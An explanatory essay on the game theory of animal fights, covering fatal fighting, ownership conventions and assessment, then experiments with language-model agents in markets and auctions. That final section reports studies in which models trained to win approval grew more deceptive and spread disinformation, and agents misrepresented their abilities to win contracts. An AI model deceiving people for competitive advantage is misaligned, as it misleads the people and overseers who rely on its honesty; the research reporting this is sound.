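Most fights between animals of the same species end without serious injury. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that animals hold back to avoid endangering the survival of their species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted an explanation based on what each individual gains. Their answer in 1973 was retaliation, according to Leimar and McNamara (2023) in *Game theory in biology*. If rivals respond to a dangerous attack with one of their own, an animal does better to keep to displays and pushing.

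Leimar and McNamara think that biologists have since found a better answer. An animal that dies or is crippled in a fight loses all its later chances to reproduce, and if it can expect many, hardly any single prize is worth the risk. The loss from an injury in the hawk–dove game therefore depends on the animal's expected future reproduction as well as on its opponent's weapons. A young animal with years of breeding ahead loses much more from the same bite than one that would have died the next week.

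In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) defined the cost of losing as the number of offspring an animal can still expect if it retreats, minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. If losing means death, the second number is zero, so the cost is all the offspring the animal could have expected after retreating.

### When a prize is worth dying for

Leimar's earlier paper with Magnus Enquist, *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), models a fight that ends when one contestant gives up or dies. The contestants learn about their relative strength as they fight. Enquist and Leimar found that the outcome depends heavily on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the future.

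A simpler version, which leaves out the learning, shows why. Let V be the number of offspring that the prize adds, and F the number that an animal still expects if it withdraws without the prize. The winner of a fight to the death gets V + F and the loser gets nothing. If two evenly matched animals fight until one dies, each expects (V + F)/2. An animal that withdraws keeps F. Persisting to the death is therefore stable in a large population if

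(V + F)/2 > F, or simply V > F.

As long as the two contestants stay evenly matched, they face the same choice at every moment, so if the fight was worth starting, it is still worth continuing. Otherwise, an animal whose chance of winning is p should continue only if p is above F/(V + F).

Suppose that two males fight over a female who would bear the winner 3 offspring:

| | Little future (F = 1) | Long future (F = 9) |
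|---|---|---|
| Offspring expected after withdrawing | 1 | 9 |
| Offspring expected from a fight to the death at even odds | 2 | 6 |
| Lowest chance of winning at which fighting on pays | 25% | 75% |

A male with few future chances to reproduce doubles his expected offspring by fighting to the death, but a male with many would lose a third of his. Even among males with many future chances, the hawk–dove formula predicts that a third will fight. Two fighters therefore meet in one of every nine encounters, and one of them dies.

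### Deadly fights without spite

A male with F = 1 fights because he expects 2 offspring instead of 1, and he would fight even in a population of a million. His rival's death matters to him only because it gets him the female. Fatal fighting and selection on relative payoff are therefore separate causes of damaging conflict, and the Nash ceiling applies to fatal fighting. A fight to the death takes one life, worth F, so the loss is smaller than the prize when V is above F.

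In the example, a contestant that dies loses 1 future offspring and the prize is worth 3, so dissipation is 33%. It is also 33% in the population with a long future, where only one encounter in nine ends in a death but each contestant that dies loses 9 future offspring. As F approaches zero, every contest becomes deadly but the waste almost disappears, because the losers would have had almost no more offspring anyway. The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of dissipation.

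Spite can make animals fight to the death over smaller prizes. The following calculation is not from a published paper. If everyone in a population of N persists to the death, and the animals meet in random pairs, Schaffer's test requires

V > F(N − 2)/N

When the prize is 3 offspring, males in a very large population fight to the death only if F, the number of future offspring a male would lose by dying, is below 3. This limit rises to 3.75 in a population of ten and to 6 in a population of four. If two males make up the whole population, they fight to the death whatever the value of F. When F is between 3 and the higher limit, a male who dies loses more offspring than the prize is worth. In a population of N with a prize worth V, this loss can reach NV/(N−2), which is also the expected total spending in a war of attrition.

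### Losers with nothing to wait for

Grafen's paper considers a population in which every animal respects ownership, so whoever holds a territory keeps it and others leave. If breeding requires a territory, territories last for some time, and vacancies are rare, then animals without a territory have almost no chance of breeding. Such an animal loses almost nothing by dying, so it should attack an owner even if it will probably lose. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect".

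A desperado fights however small his chance of winning, whereas an animal competing for a very large prize still withdraws if its chance is low enough. If the prize in the example rises from 3 offspring to 30 while F stays at 9, the lowest chance at which fighting is worthwhile falls from 75% to 23%, so a male with a 10% chance still withdraws. But if F falls to zero, the lowest chance is also zero, whatever the prize. The male then fights for 3 offspring even with a 1% chance, and showing him that he is weaker no longer makes him leave.

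The cause is a rule that always makes the same animals lose, which Grafen calls a "divisive" asymmetry. Adult size is another example, because the smallest adult would lose every dispute for the rest of its life. Giving way to older animals is not divisive, because young animals will grow old if they survive, but giving way to younger ones is, because an old animal would never win again.

Such a rule also weakens itself. When others respect ownership more strictly, a winner keeps the territory longer, which raises V, and a loser has less to gain by waiting, which lowers F. Where territories change hands often, a loser has a reason to survive because it may hold one later.

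F also depends on how often other animals fight to the death. The following example extends Grafen's point but is not his. Suppose that males can reproduce only by winning contests worth 3 offspring, and that a male who survives a contest has a 90% chance of reaching another. If a third of males fight to the death and the rest yield, F is 9. At that value a third of males should fight, so the population stays there. If all males fight to the death, F falls to about 2.5. The prize is then worth more than F, so all males should keep fighting and the population stays there as well. Two populations with the same prize and the same natural lifespan could therefore differ ninefold in the share of contests that end in a death. If the chance of reaching another contest is below 8/9, only the population in which all males fight is stable.

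### Fights over mates among insects

For newly emerged honeybee queens, F is close to zero. At most one can inherit the colony, and Leimar and McNamara report that the queens fight to the death even though they are likely to be relatives.

In many fig wasp species, wingless males hatch inside a fig and mate with the females there before the females fly away. Some males have armoured bodies and jaws that can behead a rival. When a fig contains few females, each one is a large share of a male's lifetime mating opportunities. Leimar and McNamara cite a comparison across species that found more severe injuries when fewer females emerged in a fig.

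The comparison covered 25 species from seven kinds of Malaysian fig. Researchers scored the males' injuries from 0 to 8, where a lost antenna counted half a point and a severed head counted 8. Species averages ranged from 0.05 to 5.5, and the share of males with the worst injuries ranged from under 1% to 48%. The number of females per fig ranged from about 2 to 575. After the researchers allowed for common ancestry, the number of females accounted for 28% of the variation in average injury. Estimated relatedness between the males accounted for 6%, which could easily be chance. The number of females was less clearly linked to the share of males with the worst injuries, and that link could also be chance (p = 0.10).

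Male fig wasps fight their brothers as hard as they fight strangers. Males compete only with others in the same fig, so a male who spares one brother may leave fewer females for another, which cancels the usual evolutionary benefit of helping relatives. Cook, Reuter and colleagues list other possible explanations in *Fighting in fig wasps*, including that brothers rarely share a fig or cannot recognise each other.

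Experiments can change the value of the prize directly. Liu and Hao (2019), in *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, put four males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* in an arena with one female for three hours. Females of this species mate only once, so a mated female is worth nothing to a male.

| Female in the arena | Groups of four males | Males severely injured |
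|---|---|---|
| Virgin | 23 | 34.8% |
| Already mated | 21 | 17.9% |

Severely injured males had usually lost at least two legs. With a virgin female present, 69.6% of males were injured. When Liu and Hao hid the female, her mating status made no significant difference, which suggests that males have to see or court a female to learn what she is worth. This could also explain why so many fought over a female who would never mate with them.

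The experiment varied the value of the prize, V, but not the value of the males' future, F, so it supports only half of the condition. Their future is short in any case, as *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* gives their lifespan in the field as five to eight days. Males of another wasp, *Melittobia*, are also short-lived, and according to Liu and Hao they attack any male they meet, regardless of the value of the prize. Desperados would behave this way, because V no longer matters once F is zero.

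In *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, Ali, Avila and colleagues (2025) tested several other explanations, repeating each treatment 30 times. A larger share of males died as the number in the arena rose from 2 to 32, even though no females were present, so crowding itself raises the death rate, probably because males meet more often. Death rates among brothers and among unrelated males did not differ significantly, in pairs or in groups of eight. This result does not justify Ali and colleagues' rejection of Hamilton's theory of kin selection, because the theory predicts no restraint between brothers who compete only with each other, and the males may not have recognised their brothers anyway.

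Ali and colleagues also varied the number of females. This comes closer to changing a male's future, because a male who loses one mate can look for another. Most deaths occurred when there were the fewest females, as the condition predicts. But they also report that adding females did not significantly reduce fighting overall, so the support is mixed.

Dangerous weapons may also cause deaths, but they may instead result from deadly fighting. Leimar and McNamara describe how horns and tusks in many animals began small and sharp, then grew into large structures used mostly for display and pushing. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps instead became better at killing. Comparing heavily armed species with lightly armed ones would therefore not separate the effects of weaponry from those of future value.

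The closest quantitative test comes from the bowl and doily spider, whose males fight over females' webs, which are hard to find. Leimar and McNamara report that researchers successfully fitted a version of the 1990 model to these fights, including whether a fight ended in a lethal injury or with one male giving up.

### A long-lived bird that fights to the death

The common loon, a North American diving bird, looks like a counterexample. Many loons live into their twenties, so a male who loses a fight should usually have a future worth preserving. Pairs defend the lakes where they breed, and most newcomers get a territory by evicting an owner of their own sex. The Loon Project's *New Findings* (2014) reports 226 observed or inferred takeovers, about equally divided between males and females. Most evicted owners leave and look for somewhere else to settle, but some die in the fight, especially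 males; fights between females are rarely fatal.

Old age may explain some of these deaths. Piper and Brunk (2018), in *Aging Male Loons Make a Terminal Investment in Territory Defense*, found that, compared with males aged 7 to 13, males aged 14 or more lost weight, survived less well and were three times as likely to lose their territory. The older males also gave 35% more territorial calls and were more aggressive towards intruders, but put no extra effort into feeding or guarding chicks.

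Piper and Brunk also measured what males keep after an eviction, which is close to F. Males aged 5 to 13 who found another territory held it for an average of 3.7 years, compared with 2.3 years for males aged 15 or more. On these new territories, 69% of the 73 younger males produced chicks, compared with 41% of the 17 older males. Old males therefore have less to lose, but they are not desperados in Grafen's sense, because poor territories are often vacant. Females showed no comparable decline with age, which fits with their fights being less deadly. But males are also 24% heavier, so their fights may just do more damage.

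Hartwick and Pokras report that 268 of 574 dead loons (46%) examined at a veterinary clinic between 2007 and 2015 had puncture wounds to the breastbone from fights. Females as well as males had these wounds, which ranged from minor to fatal. The sample included only dead birds, so it cannot show how common such wounds are among living ones.

Piper and Brunk offer the aggression of old males only as a possible explanation for the deaths. A project summary on the grants database Grantome lists two others: males that fight to the death may also defend their chicks unusually well, or long familiarity with a territory may make it worth more to its owner. Comparing the ages of owners who died in takeovers with those of owners who survived would help test Piper and Brunk's explanation. But familiarity also grows with age, so the comparison would have to include males of the same age who had held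 their territories for different lengths of time.

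## How ownership conventions and mutual assessment limit fights

An animal with years of breeding ahead gains from any way of settling a dispute without a fight. Both contestants may follow a rule, such as leaving a territory to whoever held it first. They may also assess which of them would win, so that the weaker one can leave. Neither method restrains an animal that will have no other chance to breed.

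### Fight if owner, yield if intruder

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) extends the basic hawk-dove game to animals that notice who arrived first. A "Bourgeois" animal fights like a hawk when it owns the territory and retreats like a dove when it is the intruder.

Suppose every animal is the owner in half of its encounters. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps the territory and nobody is hurt. A hawk among them does just as well as an owner, but as an intruder it has to fight. With a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100, the payoffs are:

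| Strategy | Payoff against Bourgeois | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 20 |
| Hawk | V/2 + (V − C)/4 | 5 |
| Dove | V/4 | 10 |

Bourgeois is therefore stable whenever C exceeds V. It also displaces the mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves. A few Bourgeois animals in that mixture earn an average of 12 against hawks and doves, the same as everyone else, but 20 against one another. Once they take over, dissipation falls from 40% to zero.

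The opposite rule, under which owners leave and intruders fight, is also stable. A Bourgeois animal that meets a follower of the opposite rule averages a payoff of −5, so whichever rule is already common keeps the other out. Under the opposite rule, territories would change hands at every visit. By Grafen's reasoning, winning would then be worth less, which makes the rule more stable because C exceeds V more easily. The rule also creates no desperados, since an owner that gives way can evict another owner later.

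Maynard Smith and Parker argued that a difference between contestants, such as ownership, could settle disputes even if it were unrelated to strength or to the value of the prize. They doubted that any real difference is completely unrelated to these factors.

A rule that gives the resource to the weaker animal can also be stable. If the weaker animal is sure to fight, the stronger one does better to retreat when its chance of winning is too low, as in fights to the death. Here the threshold is C/(V + C), or 71% in the example. Both animals must know for certain which of them is stronger, because they fight if each thinks it is the weaker one.

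### When one side leaves at once

In the classic war of attrition, two birds together spend the full value V of a territory on average, so neither gains anything on average. They can avoid this loss by following a convention in which owners are prepared to wait longer than V and intruders leave at once. Each bird then averages V/2, and an intruder that tried to outlast an owner would spend more than the territory is worth. The reverse rule, in which owners leave at once, is also stable, but Maynard Smith and Parker found a reason to expect the first. If owners have even slightly more to gain, a population that ignores ownership can be invaded by birds that persist as owners, but not by birds that persist as intruders.

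The convention can be partial when birds know only their own valuations. Suppose that owners and intruders both value territories at anything from 0 to 100 minutes of waiting. Nalebuff and Riley showed that there are then infinitely many equilibria. In each of them, an owner with valuation v leaves at the same moment as an intruder with valuation w, where

w/(100 − w) = K × v/(100 − v)

and K can be any positive number. At K = 1 ownership makes no difference. At K = 9 an owner that values the territory at 50 holds out as long as an intruder that values it at 90. Their equations give the following results:

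| | K = 1 | K = 9 | Intruders always leave at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait of an owner that values the territory at 50 | 19 | 49 | no limit |
| Longest wait of an intruder that values it at 50 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Contests won by the owner | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| Average total waiting | 33.3 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Value of the territory to the average winner | 66.7 | 60.5 | 50 |

A stronger convention more often gives the territory to the bird that needs it less, but the birds gain more from shorter waits than they lose from this. As the convention strengthens, the average value of the territory minus the waiting rises from 33.3 to 39.5 and then to 50.

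Nalebuff and Riley note that the extreme case in the last column is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. No intruder ever tests how long an owner would persist, so owners that would give up early do as well as the others and can become common. In the partial conventions, occasional serious challenges keep owners patient.

They also found that such conventions disappear if there is some chance that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in. Only one equilibrium is then left, and if owners and intruders draw their valuations from the same range, it is K = 1. Owners can then have the advantage only if they differ from intruders in what they stand to gain or spend.

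In Hammerstein and Parker's *The asymmetric war of attrition* (1981) and related work, contestants can differ in how much they value the prize and in their costs of competing. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* says that when both differ, the animal with the higher ratio of value to cost should persist. An owner that values a site at 60 and has costs of 1 a minute should outlast an intruder that values it at 90 but has costs of 2 a minute. If the two ratios are hard to tell apart and owners usually have the higher one, animals may use ownership to settle the contest instead.

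### When both claim to be the owner

A convention based on ownership fails to prevent a fight when each animal believes that it was there first. Suppose this happens in a share m of encounters in the hawk–dove example, always leading to a fight, and that the roles are clear in the rest. Bourgeois remains stable as long as m is below V/(2C − V), or 25% in the example. But once m passes (V/C)², or 16%, the animals do worse than they did in the original mixture of hawks and doves. Between 16% and 25%, the convention therefore persists even though the animals would do better without it.

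In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs created confusion over ownership by removing pairs of great tits from their territories, letting replacement pairs move in, and then releasing the original owners. The contests were longer than those between owners and ordinary intruders, and more often involved physical fighting. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Escalation first rose with the length of their stay and then fell.

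We would expect this if ownership is clear at first, then disputed, and finally clear again in favour of the replacements. But a territory may also become more valuable to a pair as they get to know it. Fights would then be fiercest when the site had become worth about as much to the newcomers as to the original pair. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

### Other reasons why owners win

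Owners usually win, but many of their wins are not evidence for a convention, because they would happen without one. Suppose that the stronger animal always wins and that ownership has no effect. If nine animals have competed for a territory in turn, its owner is the strongest of the nine, so it will beat the tenth to arrive 90% of the time.

Grafen adds that intruders may retreat without having accepted defeat. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to provoke owners into showing themselves, then leave. One that intends to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. In both cases an observer will record many quick victories for owners, and can easily miss the one serious fight. Grafen also asks why intruders would approach owners at all if they always gave way.

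Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners mostly win because they are better fighters or value the territory more. Experiments in which ownership changes without a fight can test this. If animals follow a convention, the new occupant should win however briefly it has been there. If fighting ability decides the outcome, the original owner should usually get the territory back.

### The speckled wood butterfly

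Males of the speckled wood butterfly perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. When another male arrives, the two circle each other in the air, then one chases the other away. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, a review of butterfly contests, reports no apparent physical attack in such flights, so they resemble a war of attrition more than a contest between hawks.

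In 1978 Nick Davies used this species in the best-known experiment on ownership conventions. He netted the male that owned a sunspot, waited for another male to take over the spot, and then released the original owner. The new occupant won every time, after a brief flight. For years this was the standard evidence that animals settle disputes by an arbitrary rule.

Later work did not support this. According to Leimar and McNamara, when owners in the wild temporarily left a sunspot and another male moved in, the previous owner typically won it back after an aerial contest. Being held in a net may have made Davies's males unwilling to compete, which would explain his result without any convention. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, describe his study as key but controversial support for the theory. They then tested the idea themselves and say they showed "conclusively"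 that males do not use residency as an arbitrary cue.

It is less clear what does decide these contests. The sites are worth having. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let virgin females choose between a resident and a non-resident male in a large enclosure with one sunspot. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males found females flying through the light. In another cage experiment, described by Leimar and McNamara, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted for longer and were more likely to win it. This fits the idea that owners value a site more because of what they have experienced there.

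Temperament also seems to affect who wins. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that more active and exploratory males won more often, while age and body form had little influence. The males had never competed before, and neither male in a contest was clearly the owner, so the result concerns differences between males rather than the effect of ownership.

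The failure of the butterfly case is a serious setback for the theory because the species suits a convention unusually well. Grafen had identified it as one where respect for ownership could be stable. A patch of sunlight lasts only hours, new patches keep appearing, and males probably also mate elsewhere, so a male that gives way loses little. If these males still fight over ownership, conventions are less likely in species whose territories last for years and are needed for breeding.

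### Finding out who is stronger

Assessment can settle a dispute even when the contestants know nothing about each other beforehand. Maynard Smith and Parker described a butting match between two rams in which the stronger ram has the same chance of winning every round. The damage from losing a round rises as the fight goes on, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, on a scale where the prize is worth 10. If the rams are equal, 28% of them leave when they lose the first round and the other 72% stay until they lose the fourth. If the stronger ram wins 70 to 80% of rounds, every ram stays until it loses the third. If the stronger ram wins 95% or more, every ram leaves when it loses the first.

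In Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's sequential assessment model of 1983, contestants combine everything they have learned so far, unlike the rams in the previous model, which look only at the last round. Each exchange, such as a push or a clash of antlers, gives them a rough measurement of their relative strength, and the average of many measurements is more reliable than any one of them. An animal leaves once its estimate falls below a threshold.

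A simplified version shows why even fights last longest. Let d be the stronger animal's advantage, and suppose that each exchange shows d plus a random error with standard deviation s. Both animals keep a running total, and whichever is behind leaves when the total against it reaches b. If the total moves in small steps, the average number of exchanges is

(b/d) × tanh(bd/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. As d shrinks to zero, the average length rises to b²/s². With s = 1 and b = 5:

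| Advantage of the stronger animal (d) | Average number of exchanges | Chance that the stronger animal wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – |
| 0.2 | 19 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 5 | Over 99.9% |

When one contestant has an advantage of 1, each exchange adds about 1 to the total, which reaches 5 after about five exchanges. Between equal contestants, the total moves only by chance and takes about 25 exchanges to drift that far. If every exchange takes the same effort, a clearly unequal pair uses about a fifth as much as an even one.

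If an animal leaves when its total deficit reaches 5, its average must be −5 after one exchange but only −0.2 after 25. It therefore needs very strong evidence to leave early, when its estimate is unreliable, and only slight evidence later. Enquist and Leimar's threshold works in the same way, but it also depends on the value of the prize and the fitness lost in each exchange, and the two contestants in their model make separate errors.

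An extended version of the model predicts that fights should begin with behaviour that takes little energy or risk but is uninformative. They should move on to more strenuous or dangerous behaviour, which is more informative, only if the contestants are closely matched. Leimar and McNamara report qualitative agreement with fights between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*. Red deer stags likewise roar first, then walk side by side, and lock antlers last. In some other species, fights have no clear phases.

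Assessment works only if strength is hard to fake. Maynard Smith and Parker considered an animal with a mane that makes it look bigger than it is. If rivals cannot detect the bluff, it spreads. An animal that can detect it may gain by challenging rivals that only look big, but it also gets into fights that others avoid by going along with appearances. If the two situations are equally common, detecting the bluff is advantageous only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. A population can therefore go on respecting manes where fighting is very dangerous, even if its members can detect the bluff.

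### Assessment or endurance?

Long fights between equals could occur even if neither animal knows anything about its rival, though biologists long treated them as evidence that animals assess each other. In what biologists call self-assessment, each contestant continues until its own costs reach a limit. The fight ends when one contestant, usually the weaker, reaches its limit, so its length depends on the loser alone.

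Suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that pairs form at random. A weak loser will usually have met a much stronger rival, while a strong loser can only have met one slightly stronger. Short fights will therefore tend to be unequal ones. The table gives the correlations with the length of the fight if it depends only on the loser's strength, and if it depends only on the difference between the two:

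| | Loser's strength decides | Difference decides |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | −0.5 | −1 |
| Loser's strength | +1 | +0.5 |
| Winner's strength | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the last row differs in sign. Phillip Taylor and Robert Elwood made the general point with simulations in 2003 and advised biologists to analyse winners and losers separately. A surprising finding in male orb-weaving spiders helped prompt their work. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes how the males stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs, apparently to compare them. Yet the winner's size had no effect on how long the contest lasted.

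A negative correlation between contest duration and the winner's strength can also arise without mutual assessment. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, explain that a strong rival may do more damage and so bring the loser to its limit sooner. This process, which biologists call cumulative assessment, produces the same correlations as mutual assessment even though the loser has learned nothing about the winner.

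Briffa and Elwood distinguish sequential from cumulative assessment by how a fight's intensity changes. Under sequential assessment, intensity should rise from one phase to the next but stay level within each phase, while under cumulative assessment it can rise or fall within a phase. Fights in hermit crabs and fallow deer don't fit sequential assessment. When hermit crabs fight over shells, the attacker raps its shell against the defender's with vigour that both rises and falls. Fallow deer clash less often as a fight goes on.

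*All by myself?* (2019), which combined the results of earlier studies, found more support for self-assessment, in which each animal fights to the limit of its own endurance, than for mutual assessment. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, expected mutual assessment in species that fight with weapons, because those have the most to gain by leaving early. Instead, the results from 22 such species fitted self-assessment, as stronger losers fought for longer and the winner's strength had no consistent effect. In 14 species with less dangerous contests, they found no consistent rule. By their count, five of these seemed to use self-assessment, five mutual assessment, and four fitted neither.

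Massote and colleagues suggest that dangerous fighting evolves where losers are unlikely to breed, so an animal gains little by leaving a fight early. That would also explain why ownership conventions and mutual assessment limit fights least where fights do the most harm. But they used weapons as a proxy for the fitness lost by fighting, which nobody has measured over a lifetime in most species.

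Their results may also understate how much assessment occurs, because an animal that leaves at the first sight of a bigger rival may never enter a data set on fights. Massote and colleagues also mention species whose members assess each other while displaying, then switch to self-assessment once they make contact. Analyzing the fight as a whole can obscure this change. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue that individuals differ too, and that mutual assessment is the midpoint of a range from attending only to oneself to attending only to the rival.

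### Do the brakes hold in a small population?

Selection on relative payoff makes ownership conventions and mutual assessment less effective at limiting fights, because an intruder that attacks harms the owner as well as itself. The results in this part come from applying Schaffer's test directly, not from a published paper.

In the hawk–dove example, a Bourgeois intruder gets nothing and leaves the owner with 40. If it attacks instead, both expect −30. The attack costs the intruder 30 and the owner 70. In a population of N that meets in random pairs, it lowers the average of the other N − 1 animals by 70/(N−1), which is more than 30 if there are only two or three animals. In general, the ownership convention is stable if

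C > NV/(N−2)

The opposite convention has to meet the same condition. In wars of attrition, owners must be prepared to wait longer than NV/(N−2), which is also the average planned wait when there is no convention. If the two contestants are the whole population, no injury is severe enough and no planned wait is long enough to protect the convention.

Assessment is more robust when fights cause injuries. Suppose that an animal knows its chance of winning and faces a rival that is sure to fight. To maximise its own payoff, it should fight only if that chance is above C/(V + C). Under selection on relative payoff, the limit is multiplied by (N−1)/N:

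| Population (N) | Injury cost above which the convention is stable (V = 40) | Chance of winning above which an animal fights (V = 40, C = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 35.7% |
| 4 | 80 | 53.6% |
| 10 | 50 | 64.3% |
| 100 | 40.8 | 70.7% |
| Very large | 40 | 71.4% |

Even in a population of two, an animal with a 30% chance of winning does better to leave than to fight. If it fights, its expected loss is 58 and its rival's is 2, which puts it 56 behind, whereas giving up the prize puts it only 40 behind, so only more closely matched pairs fight.

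This depends on the loser suffering the injury. In a war of attrition between the only two members of a population, an animal never gains by leaving first, so it should stay even if it is almost certain to lose. Most animals probably compete in populations large enough for these effects of population size to be negligible, since with 100 animals the convention requires injuries to be only 2% more harmful than in an infinite population.

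## How AI agents behave in contests

AI agents are programs built on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that follow written prompts. They would be better subjects for testing the theory than animals or students, because an experimenter can control what they know about their rivals, how many agents there are and whose behaviour spreads. But no study appears to have compared their spending with the finite-population ESS, and few have put them in contests at all. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies comparing language models with people in strategic games and found none that used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction.

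In most experiments, an unchanged model plays a game. No behaviour has had the chance to replace another, so overspending in these experiments is not evidence of selection. The theory applies only to models rewarded for success during training and to populations in which agents copy whoever did well.

### Populations in which successful prompts spread

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let selection act on the prompts of 20 agents. All of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes were free but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or short piece of text, that they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the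 five most profitable agents. In a control without money, chance alone decided which prompts spread. The averages over ten runs of each version were:

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have worked out a strategy. When tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed even though wrong answers earned nothing, because agents that wrote less also made more calculation errors. The changes in the control could be due to chance, but they might mean that the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewords them. Without the control, it would be easy to mistake such a tendency for an effect of selection.

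Each agent's pay in this market is independent of what the others do, so the market is not a contest. An agent that earns 10 more units also gains 10 units on every other agent, so selection on relative payoff favours the same prompts as self-interest does. Selection therefore reduced waste. When tokens cost money, the average agent's loss fell from 209 units in the first round to 60 in the last.

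Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which payoffs did depend on other agents. Agents could donate resources to each other, and the most successful half of each generation advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Both groups were under the same selection rule, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the rule. The experiment had no control for changes that the models make when they write new strategies.

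In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), less successful users copy the model choice and general attitude of more successful ones, and their agents then play in groups of 4 or 64. The agents contribute to a common fund or share a limited resource. Selfish players usually hold back contributions or take too much in such games, so this behaviour is not evidence of spite. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses replicator dynamics to predict which of three types of agent would take over. This method assumes an infinite population, which rules out the spite that small populations favour.

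*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile environments, which proved catastrophic for them. The tournaments could change how common each model was, but the models already had their tendencies to exploit or cooperate when they entered.

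### Agents trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win approval from simulated audiences. The models that wrote advertisements sold 6.3% more, but their marketing became 14.0% more deceptive. Those that campaigned in elections raised their share of the vote by 4.9% and spread 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful, so the wording of the task doesn't explain the deception. Miscalculation doesn't explain it either, because the models did win more approval.

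El and Zou's results do not show selection on relative payoff. When one candidate gains vote share, the others lose it, so a selfish candidate and a spiteful one want the same thing. A selfish seller would also lie if lying brought in customers and carried no penalty. The results concern success and honesty, not effort that reduced the models' payoffs, so there is no Nash level of effort for the models to exceed. The training may also have brought out habits the models had already learned from human advertising and campaigning.

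A model rewarded only for winning should overspend in a population of any size. Its spending doesn't reduce its reward, so it does best to spend its whole budget. An experiment on the effect of relative payoff therefore has to deduct each agent's spending from its reward.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by Ying and colleagues in 2026, in which agents in a simulated business bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on how they did. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent improved through individual learning instead of copying the others.

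*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) tested older learning algorithms, not language models, on two-player Tullock contests in which players had private information and r was 0.5, 1 or 1.5. In under two seconds, the algorithms found strategies that neither player could improve on by more than about 0.01%. They searched for each player's best reply and were not rewarded for outdoing a rival, so they reached the Nash level, as the convergence theorems for such learners would suggest.

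### Unchanged models in all-pay auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an all-pay auction with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and no human subjects. Each auction had three bidders, whose values for the prize varied at random between $0 and $99. The prompt included the rule that everyone would pay their own bid. After each round, all three bidders saw every bid and everyone's profit. Across five experiments of 15 rounds each, 213 of the 225 bids were below the bidder's own value.

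That sounds restrained, but calculating bidders always stay below their own value in this auction. The Nash bid for a value of v is

2v³/(3 × 99²)

or about $8.50 for a value of $50 and $66 for a value of $99. An agent that valued the prize at $50 and bid $40 would count as underbidding, yet it would be spending nearly five times the Nash amount.

A better test would compare the models' average bid with the Nash average, $16.50, and with the average expected under selection. If selection acted on closed groups of three, each bid should be 1.5 times the Nash bid, according to an unpublished extension of Ireland's argument. The average would then be $24.75, and the three bidders would together spend $74.25, which equals the prize's average value to the winner. Shah and colleagues have published their data, so others can make the comparison. An average near $24.75 would still not be evidence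 of selection, because these models did not evolve.

The experiments provide more evidence on whether models imitate human text. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, about two thirds of human bids exceed the bidder's value, while about two thirds of the models' bids fell below it. Models that simply reproduced human habits should err in the same direction as people. GPT-5-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium in the private-value auctions where it gave usable bids. Teo suggests that models find the solutions to well-known games in their training text. If so, we could not infer from good play in a textbook contest how they behave in an unfamiliar one.

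### Dollar auctions, waiting games and hawk–dove

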